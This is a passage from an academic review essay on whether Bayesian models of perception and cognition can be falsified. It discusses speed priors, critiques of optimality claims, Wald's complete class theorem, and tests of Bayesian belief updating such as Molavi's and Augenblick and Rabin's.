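A stricter test is to recover the prior in one task and use it unchanged in another. *Biased perception leads to biased action* did this by fixing five people's priors in advance and using them to simulate how people would intercept a moving target. But the paper noted that nobody had yet measured the speeds that reach the human retina.

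Muller, Matthis and colleagues (2023) made part of that measurement in *Retinal motion statistics during natural locomotion*. They recorded the eye and body movements of about ten people walking outdoors, reconstructed the terrain from video, and calculated how the image moved across the retina. Motion was slow near the centre of gaze, because walkers keep their eyes on one spot of ground as they move forward, then shift their gaze to another. It was faster further out. The average speed was 28.8 degrees per second in the lower part of the visual field and 13.6 in the upper part.

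The slow motion at the centre of gaze is partly an assumption, since the main analysis treats the eyes as perfectly fixed on their target. The measured slip had a median of 0.83 degrees per fixation, or roughly 3 to 4 degrees per second over a fixation of 200 to 300 milliseconds. Muller and colleagues consider this an overestimate. The data also cover only walking over solid ground, with no moving cars or leaves.

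These measurements support a slow prior for central vision but not for the edges of the visual field. Researchers had already reasoned that the prior should differ there because images in the periphery mostly stream outward as people move, as the 2013 review *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* explains. When Zhang, Kwon and Tadin tested this idea in 2013, people saw stationary objects in the periphery drift outward, and saw objects moving inward at up to 7 degrees per second as still. This is the best evidence for a learned speed prior, because the researchers predicted an unknown illusion from the motion people normally see and then found it. Sotiropoulos, Seitz and Seriès had already shown in 2011 that exposure to fast motion changes how people see ambiguous motion, so the prior seems to depend on experience.

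Evidence from hearing is weaker. Senna, Parise and Ernst (2015), in *Hearing in slow-motion*, found that people also underestimate the speed of unreliable moving sounds, as a prior favouring slow speeds predicts. But they had noted beforehand that sounds might have different statistics from sights, and so produce a different prior. If people had judged the speeds correctly, a Bayesian could have said that hearing has a flat prior.

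Another explanation of the illusions doesn't need a slow prior. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) trained an artificial neural network to recognise speed and direction in 64,000 short clips, made by sliding photographs across a small window. Every speed was equally common, so the network couldn't learn that slow movement is more likely. But speed and contrast are related in moving natural images, so low contrast is a clue to slow movement. In behavioural tests with people, this association accounted for the illusions better than the slow prior did.

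If Rideaux and Welchman are right, Weiss and colleagues chose the wrong prior, and an experiment was able to show this. An ideal observer would still use the association between speed and contrast, because it belongs in the likelihood. Bayesians can therefore keep their framework by moving the explanation from the prior to the likelihood, which is what the critics complain about. None of these measurements shows the rising prior in central vision that would be needed to explain the reversed illusion.

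### The Bayesian reader

Dennis Norris's Bayesian reader (2006) is a model of how people recognise written words. Each word has a prior based on how common it is, and evidence about the letters builds up until one word is probable enough. Norris wrote that the model had not been influenced "in any way by consideration of the data", but Bowers and Davis list ways it changed as findings came in.

| Finding | Response |
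|---|---|
| People recognise words they learned early in life faster | The prior can include the age at which people learned a word |
| Seeing "table" for 50 milliseconds speeds up recognition of TABLE | The glimpse temporarily raises the prior of TABLE |
| Seeing "talbe" also helps | A new scheme for coding the order of letters, taken from another model |
| People can find CAT in TREECAT | Another coding scheme, which in 2012 was not yet part of the working model |

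Norris also changed how the model decides whether a string of letters is a word. In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis argue that only the claim that reading is near-optimal stayed the same.

The reply by Griffiths and colleagues, which Norris co-wrote, defends his model, the Bayesian reader, on the effect of word frequency. Words get easier to recognise in proportion to the logarithm of their frequency. Modellers build this logarithm into connectionist models, which are networks of simple connected units, because it fits the data. In the Bayesian reader it follows from Bayes' rule. In logarithms, the rule adds the evidence to the prior, so a word ten times rarer always starts the same distance further from the threshold. If evidence builds up at a steady rate, going from 100 occurrences per million to 10 should add as much time as going from 10 to 1.

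This is a real advantage, and it depends on a prior that anyone can check by counting. Replacing the letter-coding scheme is little evidence for or against Bayes' rule, because every model of reading needs such a scheme and Norris borrowed his from non-Bayesian models. Making the prior depend on the age at which a word was learned is harder to justify. A word learned at three is no more likely to appear on today's page than an equally common word learned at ten, so an ideal reader should treat them alike.

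### Choosing the task and the decision rule

In *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?*, Marcus and Davis (2013) complained that researchers studying reasoning tended to report the tasks on which people do well, and that they picked whichever version of a model fitted the data.

Marcus and Davis's main example of task selection was a 2011 study by Hamrick, Battaglia and Tenenbaum, who asked people whether towers of blocks would fall. A model with correct Newtonian physics and slightly blurred vision predicted the answers closely, and the researchers concluded that people apply Newtonian principles generally. Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam with weights on both sides. It predicted almost perfect answers, but children and many untrained adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.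 These mistakes refute the general conclusion but not the result for towers.

Their clearest case of a convenient decision rule came from a 2012 study by Frank and Goodman. Participants saw a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and heard that a speaker had used the word "blue" to refer to one of them. They then divided $100 between the objects according to which one they thought the speaker meant. Two of the objects are blue but only one is a circle, so a speaker who means the blue circle can be twice as specific by saying "circle". In Frank and Goodman's model, speakers choose words in proportion to their specificity, so this speaker says "circle" two thirds of the time. The standard rule in decision theory is to take the best option every time, which here means always saying "circle". The table shows how the listener's bets depend on which rule the model uses.

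| Speaker's rule | Listener's rule | Bet on the circle | Bet on the blue square |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to specificity | In proportion to probability | $57 | $43 |
| Always the most specific word | Either | $0 | $100 |
| In proportion to specificity | Everything on the likelier object | $100 | $0 |

Frank and Goodman used the rules in the first row, which fitted people's answers almost perfectly, and concluded that speakers act rationally according to Bayesian decision theory. Marcus and Davis note that the theory does not recommend those rules. They also suspect that asking people to bet encouraged them to spread their money, and that in conversation everyone would simply say "circle".

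Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015) replied in *Relevant and Robust* that graded choice rules are standard in models of human decisions, and that a probabilistic model can explain reasoning without implying that people are optimal at everything. This is a fair defence of the model, because such rules were in use decades before this experiment, but a poor defence of the word "rational", because the fit depends on assuming that speakers often choose the worse word. Marcus and Davis responded in *Still Searching for Principles*.

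Marcus and Davis also criticised Griffiths and Tenenbaum's study of everyday predictions for assuming that people hear about a film at a random point in its earnings, because successful films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in three days, so there was hardly any time when people could have heard that it had made $10 million. A more realistic likelihood would lower the optimal predictions, and people's answers would then be too high. The model also assumed that a favourite line is equally likely to come from anywhere in a poem, but in a collection that Marcus and Davis checked, most favourites were first or last lines. For one question, about waiting times, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had tuned the prior to people's answers.

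These objections cast more doubt on whether the answers were optimal than on whether people use priors of the right shape, since people still predicted films and lifespans differently.

Marcus and Davis were most sceptical of modellers who defend a claim of optimality by deciding that people answered a different question from the one they were asked. The best-known case is Peter Wason's card puzzle. Four cards show A, K, 2 and 7, and people must say which ones to turn over to test the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 2 on the other". Most choose the A and the 2. The logically correct choice is the A and the 7, because only an A paired with something other than a 2 can break the rule. Oaksford and Chater argued in 1994 that people treat the puzzle as gathering evidence about a rule in everyday life, where the things that rules mention are usually rare, and that this makes turning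 the 2 more informative than turning the 7. Marcus and Davis reply that people would still be making an error, by misunderstanding the instructions rather than by reasoning badly.

Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, defends Oaksford and Chater's model by arguing that psychologists of reasoning collected qualitative effects before it, and afterwards began to test detailed numerical predictions, including those of rival theories. That is a good reason to value the model, but it doesn't show that people interpret the puzzle as the model assumes.

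### Do Bayesian models have too much freedom?

Jones and Love had raised broader complaints in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They argued that most Bayesian models are poorly constrained, because modellers measure neither the environment nor the mental process, and that many merely restate existing mechanistic theories in terms of probability. They also considered Bayes' rule itself trivial, a kind of vote counting, with all the interesting content in the hypotheses and priors.

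Griffiths and colleagues accept that modellers have a lot of freedom but deny that this is special to Bayesian models. Someone who builds a connectionist model chooses its architecture, learning rule, starting state and training examples. Bayesian modellers have to write down a prior, a likelihood and a utility function, so their choices are easier to see. Griffiths and colleagues also list Bayesian models that researchers had compared with rivals, including a model of visual search tested against seven non-Bayesian alternatives.

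Hahn separates flexibility from vagueness. John Anderson's 1991 model of how people sort objects into categories is flexible, because it has an adjustable number c that determines how readily people start a new category. After n objects,

chance of a new category = (1 − c) / ((1 − c) + c × n)

With ten objects already sorted, the chance is 9% if c is 0.5 and 47% if c is 0.1. But each value of c leads to definite predictions, so researchers can try them all and compare the best with other models. Pothos and colleagues did so, and other models did better. Hahn cites a Bayesian model with no free parameters at all, for Edwards's experiments with bags of poker chips. That model failed, which is hard to square with the claim that Bayesian models can't fail.

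In their rejoinder, Bowers and Davis say they never claimed that Bayesian models have more free parameters than others. They stressed the models' flexibility because Bayesians often present them as more constrained. They still object that a successful fit is weak evidence for a particular prior and likelihood, since another pair would probably fit equally well. They also maintain that Bayesians rarely test their models against alternatives, and often choose weak ones when they do. Their example of a weak alternative is the idea that each person remembers only a couple of cases, which Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish tested. This example seems unfair, because Mozer, Pashler and Homaei had seriously proposed that idea the year before.

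### Can a framework be exempt from refutation?

The central reply to the critics is that a framework differs from a model. A model makes specific assumptions about one phenomenon, and experiments can refute it. A framework is a set of tools for building models, and Griffiths and colleagues say that it can only be productive or unproductive. They say the same of the germ theory of disease, quantum mechanics and evolution by natural selection. *How to grow a self*, a 2024 paper on how a sense of self develops, quotes their argument at length to answer the charge of unfalsifiability.

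The reply is logically sound. A prediction always depends on auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction never shows by itself which assumption is wrong. But some ways of rescuing a theory are better than others. Astronomers who found irregularities in the orbit of Uranus proposed an unseen planet, and found Neptune close to its calculated position. Proposing an unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit failed. *Evidence and Elimination* (2025) explains the difference with Bayes' rule. The more probable the data were under a theory, averaged over all the values its adjustable parts could have taken, the more they support it. Adding a planet raised that probability for Uranus, but the planet proposed for Mercury had to be finely tuned and conflicted with other evidence.

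The same reasoning applies to the speed illusions. Suppose a model allows faint patterns to look slower, faster or unchanged at high speed, and gives each outcome a probability of a third. The reversed illusion then gives that model only a third as much support as it gives a theory that firmly predicted the reversal. The outward drift in peripheral vision is more like the discovery of Neptune, because researchers predicted it in advance.

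A framework can also lose support gradually. Someone might say there is a 50% chance that the Bayesian framework is right about speed perception and, if it is, a 25% chance that the slow-prior model is the correct version. If an experiment then rules out that model, the framework's probability falls only to 0.375 / (0.375 + 0.5), or 43%. After ten such failures, each ruling out a version that held a quarter of the framework's remaining probability, the framework would be down to about 5%.

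*No Support Beyond Reach* (2026), which is about theories of consciousness, proposes a principle that fits this arithmetic. If the successes of a theory's models support its core, their failures must also count against it. The effect of failures can be very small, but it must exist and be on record. By this standard, the reply by Griffiths and colleagues is acceptable if Bayesians count failures as well as successes. Griffiths and colleagues go some way toward this when they describe an unproductive framework as one whose models need continual ad hoc patching.

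But nobody has kept such a tally, and it would be hard to agree on what to count. Experiments can contradict the claim that people weigh sight and touch optimally, and some have. It is hardly ever possible, for both mathematical and practical reasons, to rule out that some prior, likelihood and loss function would make a given behaviour optimal.

### Dropping the claim of optimality

Tauber, Navarro and colleagues (2017) proposed a way to deal with after-the-fact adjustment in *Bayesian Models of Cognition Revisited*. They distinguish two uses of Bayesian models. In the more common one, the model defines optimal behaviour, and a match with people's behaviour supports a claim that people are optimal. In the other, the model describes a psychological theory about what people believe and how they generalise, without implying that those beliefs are sensible. Tauber and colleagues want researchers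 to say which use they intend and, in the descriptive case, to estimate the priors from the data.

When people predicted how long pharaohs would reign, their answers were too high. If the prior has to come from historical records, those answers count as a departure from Bayes-optimal prediction. A descriptive modeller would instead estimate the prior from the answers and report that people believe pharaohs reigned longer than they did.

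On this approach, the prior is itself the finding, so fitting it no longer hides a failure. The critics' standards still apply. A prior that fits one set of answers should predict the answers to different questions, and a more flexible model should have to fit correspondingly better. Griffiths and colleagues value Bayesian models because a match with the best solution may explain why people behave as they do, but that explanation is lost if optimality is dropped and the prior is simply whatever fits.

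### Counting the cost of thinking

Resource-rational analysis still treats people as optimal, but by a different standard. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-Rational Analysis*, define the best mental strategy as the one with the highest expected reward after a deduction for the time and computation it uses. Exact Bayesian inference often uses too much of both, so an optimal thinker would take shortcuts.

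One application is to probability matching. If one option is right 70% of the time, people often choose it about 70% of the time, although they would be right more often if they always chose it. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that people draw samples from the posterior, imagining each possible answer in proportion to its probability, and choose the one that comes up most often. The table shows the results for two options with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

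| Samples | Chance of choosing the better option | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 5 | 84% | 63% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 70% |

Taking two extra samples raises the chance of being right by only three percentage points. If a right answer is worth ten cents, that adds about a third of a cent to the expected payoff, so taking a single sample may well be the best policy. The gain rises to over $3 if a right answer is worth $100.

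The worry is that modellers can also adjust how much effort they assume a sample takes, raising it when people are more careless than the model predicts and lowering it when they are more careful. In the 2014 task in which people saw the prior as a row of dots, Acerbi and colleagues ruled out choices based on single samples. A resource-rational modeller could reply that samples took little effort in that task. Bowers and Davis prefer to explain probability matching by a simple network with no posterior, which repeats a choice until it fails.

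Experimenters can limit this freedom by setting the penalties themselves. In 2018, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues did this for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to their first guess, by varying the penalties for time and error separately. People moved further from their first guess when the penalty for error was higher, and less far when the penalty for time was higher. The account could have failed this test, but any theory in which people save effort would predict the same two effects. A harder test would be to estimate the penalty the model assigns to each mental step in one task, then use the same value to predict the size of the errors in another.

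### The charge renewed

*The myth of the Bayesian brain* (Mangalam, 2025) restated the critique after more than a decade of such replies. It lists four ways Bayesians respond to contrary data: they adjust the priors, attribute the failure to suboptimal inference, retreat to the as-if claim, or move to another of Marr's levels. Each response may be reasonable when used once, but together they leave no result that could count against the hypothesis.

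Mangalam also says that behaviour would count against the hypothesis if, in tasks with explicit priors and likelihoods, it persistently departed from the optimum in ways that noise, heuristics or approximation can't explain. This test is strangely generous to the hypothesis. Edwards found large and persistent departures in such a task, but noise in how people perceive the strength of evidence may explain part of them, so the hypothesis would survive. If heuristics can also be used to explain departures, it is hard to think of an error that would refute it.

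Mangalam objects that modellers usually infer the priors behind visual illusions from the illusions themselves, which is a fair description of how the slow-speed prior began. Mangalam is mistaken to make the same complaint about Ernst and Banks, because they measured the noise in each sense separately. It would have been fairer as a criticism of Körding and Wolpert, who did not measure sensory noise separately.

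In a blog post about the article (*Beyond Bayes*), White (2026) suggests as a compromise that Bayesian and machine-learning methods are best for prediction, while models of brain dynamics are best for explaining causes. This doesn't answer Mangalam's main objection, which is that Bayesian models don't make risky predictions before the data are in.

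## Can any behaviour be described as Bayesian?

Mathematical proofs show that the answer depends on what the modeller has to hold fixed, though critics and defenders of Bayesian models often talk as if it were obviously yes. Many ways of behaving are not Bayes-optimal under any prior if the modeller knows how the evidence arises and how bad each error is. But if people may believe anything about how the evidence arises, almost nothing they do or say can contradict Bayes' rule.

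### Wald's theorem

The most often cited result is the complete class theorem, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. It concerns decision rules, which are plans that fix what someone will do after each piece of evidence they might receive.

Suppose a prize is in box A or box B, and a lamp points to one of them. The lamp is right 80% of the time, whichever box holds the prize. You open one box, and the two possible mistakes are equally bad. The table lists some rules you could follow.

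| Rule | Errors if the prize is in A | Errors if the prize is in B | Priors for A that make the rule optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the lamp | 20% | 20% | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| Always open A | 0% | 100% | 0.8 or more |
| Always open B | 100% | 0% | 0.2 or less |
| Follow the lamp on a random 80% of trials | 32% | 32% | None |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | None |
| Open the box the lamp doesn't point to | 80% | 80% | None |

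One rule beats another if it does at least as well wherever the prize is, and better for at least one location. A rule that no other rule beats is admissible. This is a weak requirement. Always opening A ignores the lamp, but it is admissible because no other rule can match its perfect record when the prize is in A.

With a finite number of states, as here, Wald's complete class theorem implies that every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one prior. A class of rules is complete if, for every rule outside it, some rule inside it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one.

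Plotting each rule as a point, with its error rate for box A on the horizontal axis and its error rate for box B on the vertical axis, shows why the theorem is true. People can mix rules at random, and the mixtures fill in the space between the points, so the possible rules form a solid shape without dents. In this example it is a parallelogram with "follow the lamp" at its lower left corner. The admissible rules lie along the lower left edges. From anywhere else in the shape, you can move left or down (or both) to a better rule.

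Now choose a prior, and call the probability of box A p. The expected loss of a rule is

p × error rate for A + (1 − p) × error rate for B

All the rules with the same expected loss lie on a straight line whose slope depends on p. If this line slides outward from the corner of the graph where there are no errors, the first rules it touches on the shape are the Bayes-optimal ones for that prior. Because the shape has no dents, each point on its lower left edges touches such a line for some value of p, so each admissible rule is optimal for some prior.

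With infinitely many states, as when someone estimates a distance, the theorem must also include limits of Bayes-optimal rules. Taking a noisy reading at face value is one such limit. It is admissible under squared loss, but no prior makes it optimal. A bell-shaped prior, for example, always pulls the estimate at least slightly toward its own mean. If the reading and the prior both have an SD of 0.5 cm, the reading gets half the weight. If the prior's SD is 5 cm, the reading gets 99% of the weight, and at 50 cm it gets 99.99%. As the prior's SD grows without bound, the estimate approaches the reading itself.

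Körding and Wolpert's participants could have corrected for exactly the shift they saw. That strategy is admissible, so by Wald's theorem it would have counted as Bayesian in the limiting sense. The researchers could distinguish it from the behaviour of a Bayesian observer only because they had taught every participant a particular prior.

### A rule that no prior makes optimal

The last rule in the table, opening the box the lamp doesn't point to, is not admissible, because following the lamp does better than it wherever the prize is.

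No prior makes it optimal to always open the box the lamp doesn't point to. When the lamp points to A, the odds on A become four times the prior odds, because the lamp is four times as likely to point to A when the prize is there as when it is in B. Opening B is then optimal only if the prior for B was at least 0.8. When the lamp points to B, opening A is optimal only if the prior for A was at least 0.8. Both conditions can't hold, because the two priors sum to 1. Weighting one error more heavily doesn't help, since that affects the choice in the same way as making the corresponding state more probable.

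Under a version of Wald's theorem used in *Choosing how to choose* (2025), if no assignment of probabilities makes a strategy optimal, then some Bayesian strategy does better than it in every state. Here the contrarian errs 80% of the time in both states, while the lamp-follower errs 20% of the time.

Few people would act like the contrarian, but many follow the lamp on 80% of trials, which is called probability matching. By the same argument, no single prior makes this optimal. Choosing at random is optimal only when both options are equally good, so a person who randomises after both signals would need a posterior of 0.5 after both. That requires a prior for A of 0.2 when the lamp points to A and 0.8 when it points to B.

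The contrarian looks Bayesian if we allow them a false belief about the lamp. Suppose they think it is right only 20% of the time. A lamp pointing to A is then good evidence for B, so opening B is the best choice. With a prior of 0.5, any believed reliability below 50% has the same effect. Such a person is a misspecified observer. Wald's theorem doesn't cover this case, because its error rates are calculated from the lamp's true reliability.

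Probability matching can be described as Bayes-optimal just as easily. Someone who thinks the lamp is uninformative and both boxes are equally likely has no reason to prefer either box on any trial, so any choice is optimal. Following the lamp 80% of the time is then optimal, but so is following it 10% of the time, so this belief gives no reason to expect matching rather than any other pattern.

Any pattern of choices can be described as Bayes-optimal if people are allowed to hold any beliefs about the signals, but not if they know how reliable the signals are and want to avoid errors.

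### What psychiatry papers have made of the theorem

The theorem often comes up in work on active inference, a theory in which people act to bring about the sensations they expect. *What is value* (Friston, Adams and Montague, 2012) states it correctly: any admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for at least one pair of prior and cost function, and possibly for more than one.

Moutoussis, Fearon and colleagues make a looser claim in *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)* (2014), a review of how people form beliefs about their own character. Under the heading "The embarrassment of Bayesian riches", they write that "any behaviour can be explained as optimal Bayesian inference" for some set of priors and some utility function. They don't attribute this to Wald. With a free choice of utility function, the claim is trivially true, because any behaviour is optimal for a person who values all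 outcomes equally.

Moutoussis and colleagues see the freedom to choose priors and utilities as a problem because it makes it hard to tell whether a patient's unusual behaviour comes from a poor model of the world or from faulty inference. They think that some behaviour, for instance in dementia or drug-induced psychosis, very probably comes from faulty inference, even though a modeller could find beliefs that would make it optimal.

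According to *The Active Inference Model of Coherence Therapy* (Chamberlin, 2023), Wald's complete class theorem suggests that "for any behavior, there is a prior belief" that makes it Bayes-optimal. This version of the theorem omits both the utility function and the word "admissible". In Coherence Therapy, a form of psychotherapy, the therapist treats a symptom as the sensible result of a belief the client isn't aware of, and tries to uncover that belief. Wald's theorem doesn't guarantee that the belief exists, so it doesn't provide a foundation for this approach.

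The review by Moutoussis and colleagues gives the example of a severely depressed woman who receives a present and goes on thinking badly of herself. A strong enough prior explains this, because it outweighs the evidence. But if the present made her think worse of herself, no prior could explain that as long as she believed that people give more presents to those they like. She would have to believe something different about presents, perhaps that people give them out of pity, and a therapist who looked only for a gloomy prior would miss this.

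Writers on active inference often use "prior beliefs" for everything in a person's model of the world, including beliefs about how the evidence arises. In that sense, Chamberlin's sentence is much closer to the truth, but it no longer follows from Wald's theorem, which takes the likelihood as given.

### Expecting evidence that never comes

Choices show only part of what people believe. A researcher who could see people's exact probabilities, before and after the evidence, might seem to have a much better chance of catching them breaking Bayes' rule.

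Suppose a doctor sees many patients, half of whom have flu. Before each examination, the doctor puts the chance of flu at 0.5. Afterwards, the doctor puts it at 0.8 for half of the patients and 0.9 for the other half. Every examination makes the doctor more confident that the patient has flu, which looks like a strong tendency to see what one expects to see. Could this doctor be a Bayesian?

*The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2021) considers a researcher who knows people's prior and the whole distribution of their posteriors, but not what they believe about the evidence. People count as Bayesian if they assign probabilities to the combinations of state and signal, don't rule out any signal that really occurs, and update by Bayes' rule. The other assumptions all make it easier to detect a non-Bayesian. Molavi assumes a very large number of people who share the same prior, respond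 to signals in the same way, and report their beliefs without error.

A researcher will almost never catch someone violating Bayes' rule, because every possible distribution of posteriors is consistent with it if there are finitely many states and the prior gives each of them some probability.

The proof constructs the beliefs that make people Bayesian. The trick is to suppose that they expected an extra signal, which never arrived. For the doctor, it works out like this (the symptoms are only labels):

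| Finding | How often the doctor expected it | How often it occurs | Probability of flu after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sore throat | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.8 |
| Fever | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.9 |
| Neither | 1/2 | Never | 0.15 |

The doctor's expected posterior is ¼ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.15 = 0.5, which equals the prior, so the doctor has not violated Bayes' rule. The doctor expected half of the patients to have neither symptom, which would have been good evidence against flu, but every patient had one or the other.

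The general recipe has one adjustable number, c. People expect each real signal 1/c as often as it occurs, and they give the remaining probability, (c − 1)/c, to the signal that never comes. After that signal, the probability of each state would be

(c × prior − average observed posterior) / (c − 1)

With c = 2, this gives the doctor's 0.15. c only has to be big enough that the result is never negative. If the prior gives every state some probability, such a c always exists.

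In Molavi's example, people start with a belief of 0.5, a quarter of them move to 0.8, and the rest become certain. Even these people could be Bayesian if they had thought they might receive a signal that would prove them wrong.

Two kinds of belief change still can't be described as Bayesian, though neither exception will matter to many modellers. If the prior for a state is zero, no evidence can raise it, as with the friend who died twenty years ago. *Misspecified Bayesianism* (Molavi, 2025) shows that when a quantity has no upper limit, posteriors also can't have heavier tails than the prior. For example, if someone's prior is a bell curve, in which extreme values are vanishingly rare, but their posteriors make those values only fairly rare, the ratio of posterior to prior grows without limit as the values get more extreme, so no c is big enough.

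Molavi concludes that almost any non-Bayesian way of updating looks the same to an observer as Bayesian updating with false beliefs about the signals. The result applies to most of the biases that psychologists have found in stated beliefs.

For the doctor's excuse to bring the expected posterior down to 0.5, they must have given findings that never occur a total probability of more than 37.5%, whatever they thought about the relative frequency of sore throats and fevers. A doctor who believed this would have put the chance of seeing 20 patients without any such finding at less than one in 10,000. A sensible Bayesian would have changed their mind about the symptoms long before the 20th patient. Molavi's theorem covers only a single revision of belief, so it can hold without any explanation of why people keep expecting evidence that doesn't come.

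### If people expect only the signals that occur

Shmaya and Yariv (2016), in *Experiments on Decisions under Uncertainty*, point out that a laboratory experiment always tests both the theory of updating and the participants' conjectures about the experiment together. They find that "anything goes" if these conjectures are unrestricted, and that even overconfidence and a refusal to change one's mind are then consistent with standard updating.

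They then consider people who expect only the signals that really occur. Bayes' rule now requires the prior to be an average of the posteriors, with some weight on each. With only two states, the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest posteriors, unless the evidence never changes anyone's mind.

The doctor fails this test because any average of 0.8 and 0.9 is at least 0.8, so a doctor who expected to end up at one or the other could not have started at 0.5. More generally, Bayesians can't expect to become more confident in a hypothesis. If you know that tomorrow's evidence will raise your confidence whatever it turns out to be, you should already be more confident today.

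Philosophers have reached a similar condition. In 1982, Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell asked when a move from one prior to one posterior could result from learning that some proposition is true, even if the person couldn't say what the proposition was. With finitely many states, the only requirement is that the posterior gives zero probability to every state the prior had excluded. *Superconditioning* (Huttegger, 2024) extends this to the whole set of posteriors a person might end up with. They can all result from this kind of learning if and only if the prior is a weighted average of them.

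The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the example of looking at a chair in a dimly lit room and becoming fairly confident, but not certain, that it is brown. There may be no sentence that expresses exactly what you saw. Most perception is like this, and Huttegger's theorem means that researchers can still ask whether the change in belief could have come from learning something, even if the person can't say what they learned.

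Huttegger concludes that a change of belief that breaks the weighted-average condition probably wasn't a response to evidence, and was therefore irrational. The doctor looks irrational by this standard but not by Molavi's, because Huttegger considers all the posteriors the person might have reached, while Molavi considers only those the researcher saw. Molavi's result therefore allows for the missing finding.

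People can meet Shmaya and Yariv's condition and still be badly wrong. Suppose a second doctor, who also starts at 0.5, says 0.9 for nine patients in ten and 0.4 for the tenth. The starting value lies between the two answers, so this doctor could be a Bayesian who expects the 0.9 finding in only one patient in five (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5). The finding actually appears in nine patients in ten, but the condition doesn't require people to know how common each signal is.

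### If people also know how often each signal occurs

If the observer knows these frequencies accurately, the condition is much stricter, and the average posterior must equal the prior exactly. Economists call this Bayes plausibility.

The blood test for lung cancer shows why. Among 200,000 young men, 2,985 test positive and should each have a 1/3 probability of being ill, while the other 197,015 test negative and should each have a probability of about 0.000025. Those probabilities add up to 995 ill men in the first group and 5 in the second. The total is the same 1,000 as before the test, because the test helps identify which men are ill without changing how many are.

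The table compares the three sets of assumptions for people who start with a prior of 0.5.

| Posteriors | People may expect any signals | People expect only signals that occur | People also know the true frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 half the time, 0.9 half the time | Could be Bayesian | Not Bayesian | Not Bayesian |
| 0.9 nine times in ten, 0.4 one time in ten | Could be Bayesian | Could be Bayesian | Not Bayesian |
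| 0.9 half the time, 0.1 half the time | Could be Bayesian | Could be Bayesian | Could be Bayesian |

The strictest condition holds on average over many cases in which the state varies as often as the prior implies, but it needn't hold when everyone is judging the same case. Suppose 100 people each consult their own lamp about one pair of boxes, and the prize is in A. About 80 of the lamps will point to A, and those people will put the probability of A at 0.8. The other 20 will put it at 0.2. The average is 0.68, not 0.5, though everyone has followed Bayes' rule with accurate beliefs. So a shift in a crowd's average belief after a single event doesn't show whether the crowd is Bayesian.

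### How far should beliefs move?

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows how to test people's updating without knowing what evidence they saw or what they should have concluded from it. The test assumes that people know the true frequencies. A Bayesian changes their beliefs because they have learned something, so over time large changes in belief should come with a lot of learning.

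If someone assigns probability π to an event, their uncertainty can be measured as π × (1 − π), which is largest at π = 0.5 and zero when they are certain. The movement in their belief is the sum of the squared changes in that probability. For a Bayesian with accurate expectations, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

In their example, a person watches two tosses of a fair coin and tracks the probability that both will be heads. The probability starts at 1/4, so the initial uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. After both tosses, the uncertainty is zero.

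| Tosses | Probability of two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4, then 1/2, then 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4, then 0, then 0 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4, then 0, then 0 | 1/16 |

The four sequences are equally likely, so the average movement is 12/16 divided by four, or 3/16. The average would be the same for any other event whose probability started at 1/4 and ended at 0 or 1, however the news arrived.

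The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability changes from π to π′ in one step, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2π − 1) × (π − π′)

By the average-posterior condition, a Bayesian's expected value for π′ is π, so the right-hand side is zero on average. The difference is positive when a belief above 0.5 falls or a belief below 0.5 rises, so people whose beliefs keep drifting back toward 50% fail the test by showing too much movement.

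One person's beliefs about one event can be enough to fail a test of Bayesian updating. If a Bayesian starts at 0.5, there is less than a 5% chance that the squares of their changes in belief will add up to more than 2.69. Someone who moved between 0.3 and 0.7 seventeen times would exceed that total, and the test doesn't require judging whether any particular change of mind was reasonable. However, no single sequence can show that someone's beliefs moved too little.

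Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and revised their probabilities as news came in. On average, their beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Augenblick and Rabin also show, in a simple model, that neglecting base rates and overreacting to evidence both lead to too much movement, while underreaction and sufficiently strong confirmation bias lead to too little. The excess movement therefore helps narrow down the forecasters' errors, but it doesn't identify a single bias.

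Two other sets of data came closer to equality. An algorithm's estimates of the home team's chance of winning moved slightly too little as baseball games progressed. In prices from the sports betting exchange Betfair, the two quantities were nearly equal once the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. But the quantities can also be equal overall because errors in opposite directions cancel out, like the early and late errors that Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler found in betting prices.

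The test doesn't catch every case. It misses the doctor because the term 2π − 1 is zero at a prior of 0.5. When the doctor's belief goes from 0.5 to 0.8, movement is 0.09, and uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. When it goes to 0.9, both figures are 0.16. Comparing the average posterior with the prior would catch the doctor, so it is worth running both tests.

The test also needs probabilities, which is a more serious limit for research on perception. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if people report only best estimates, such as of next year's inflation or the height of a bar, any sequence of estimates is very likely under some way of generating evidence. An estimate that jumps repeatedly between 0.01 and 0.99 would be very strange if the true value had to be 0 or 1, but unremarkable if it could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. To test estimates, a researcher must also know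 how uncertain the person is about the quantity. In most of the experiments on perception and movement, people gave only estimates or choices.

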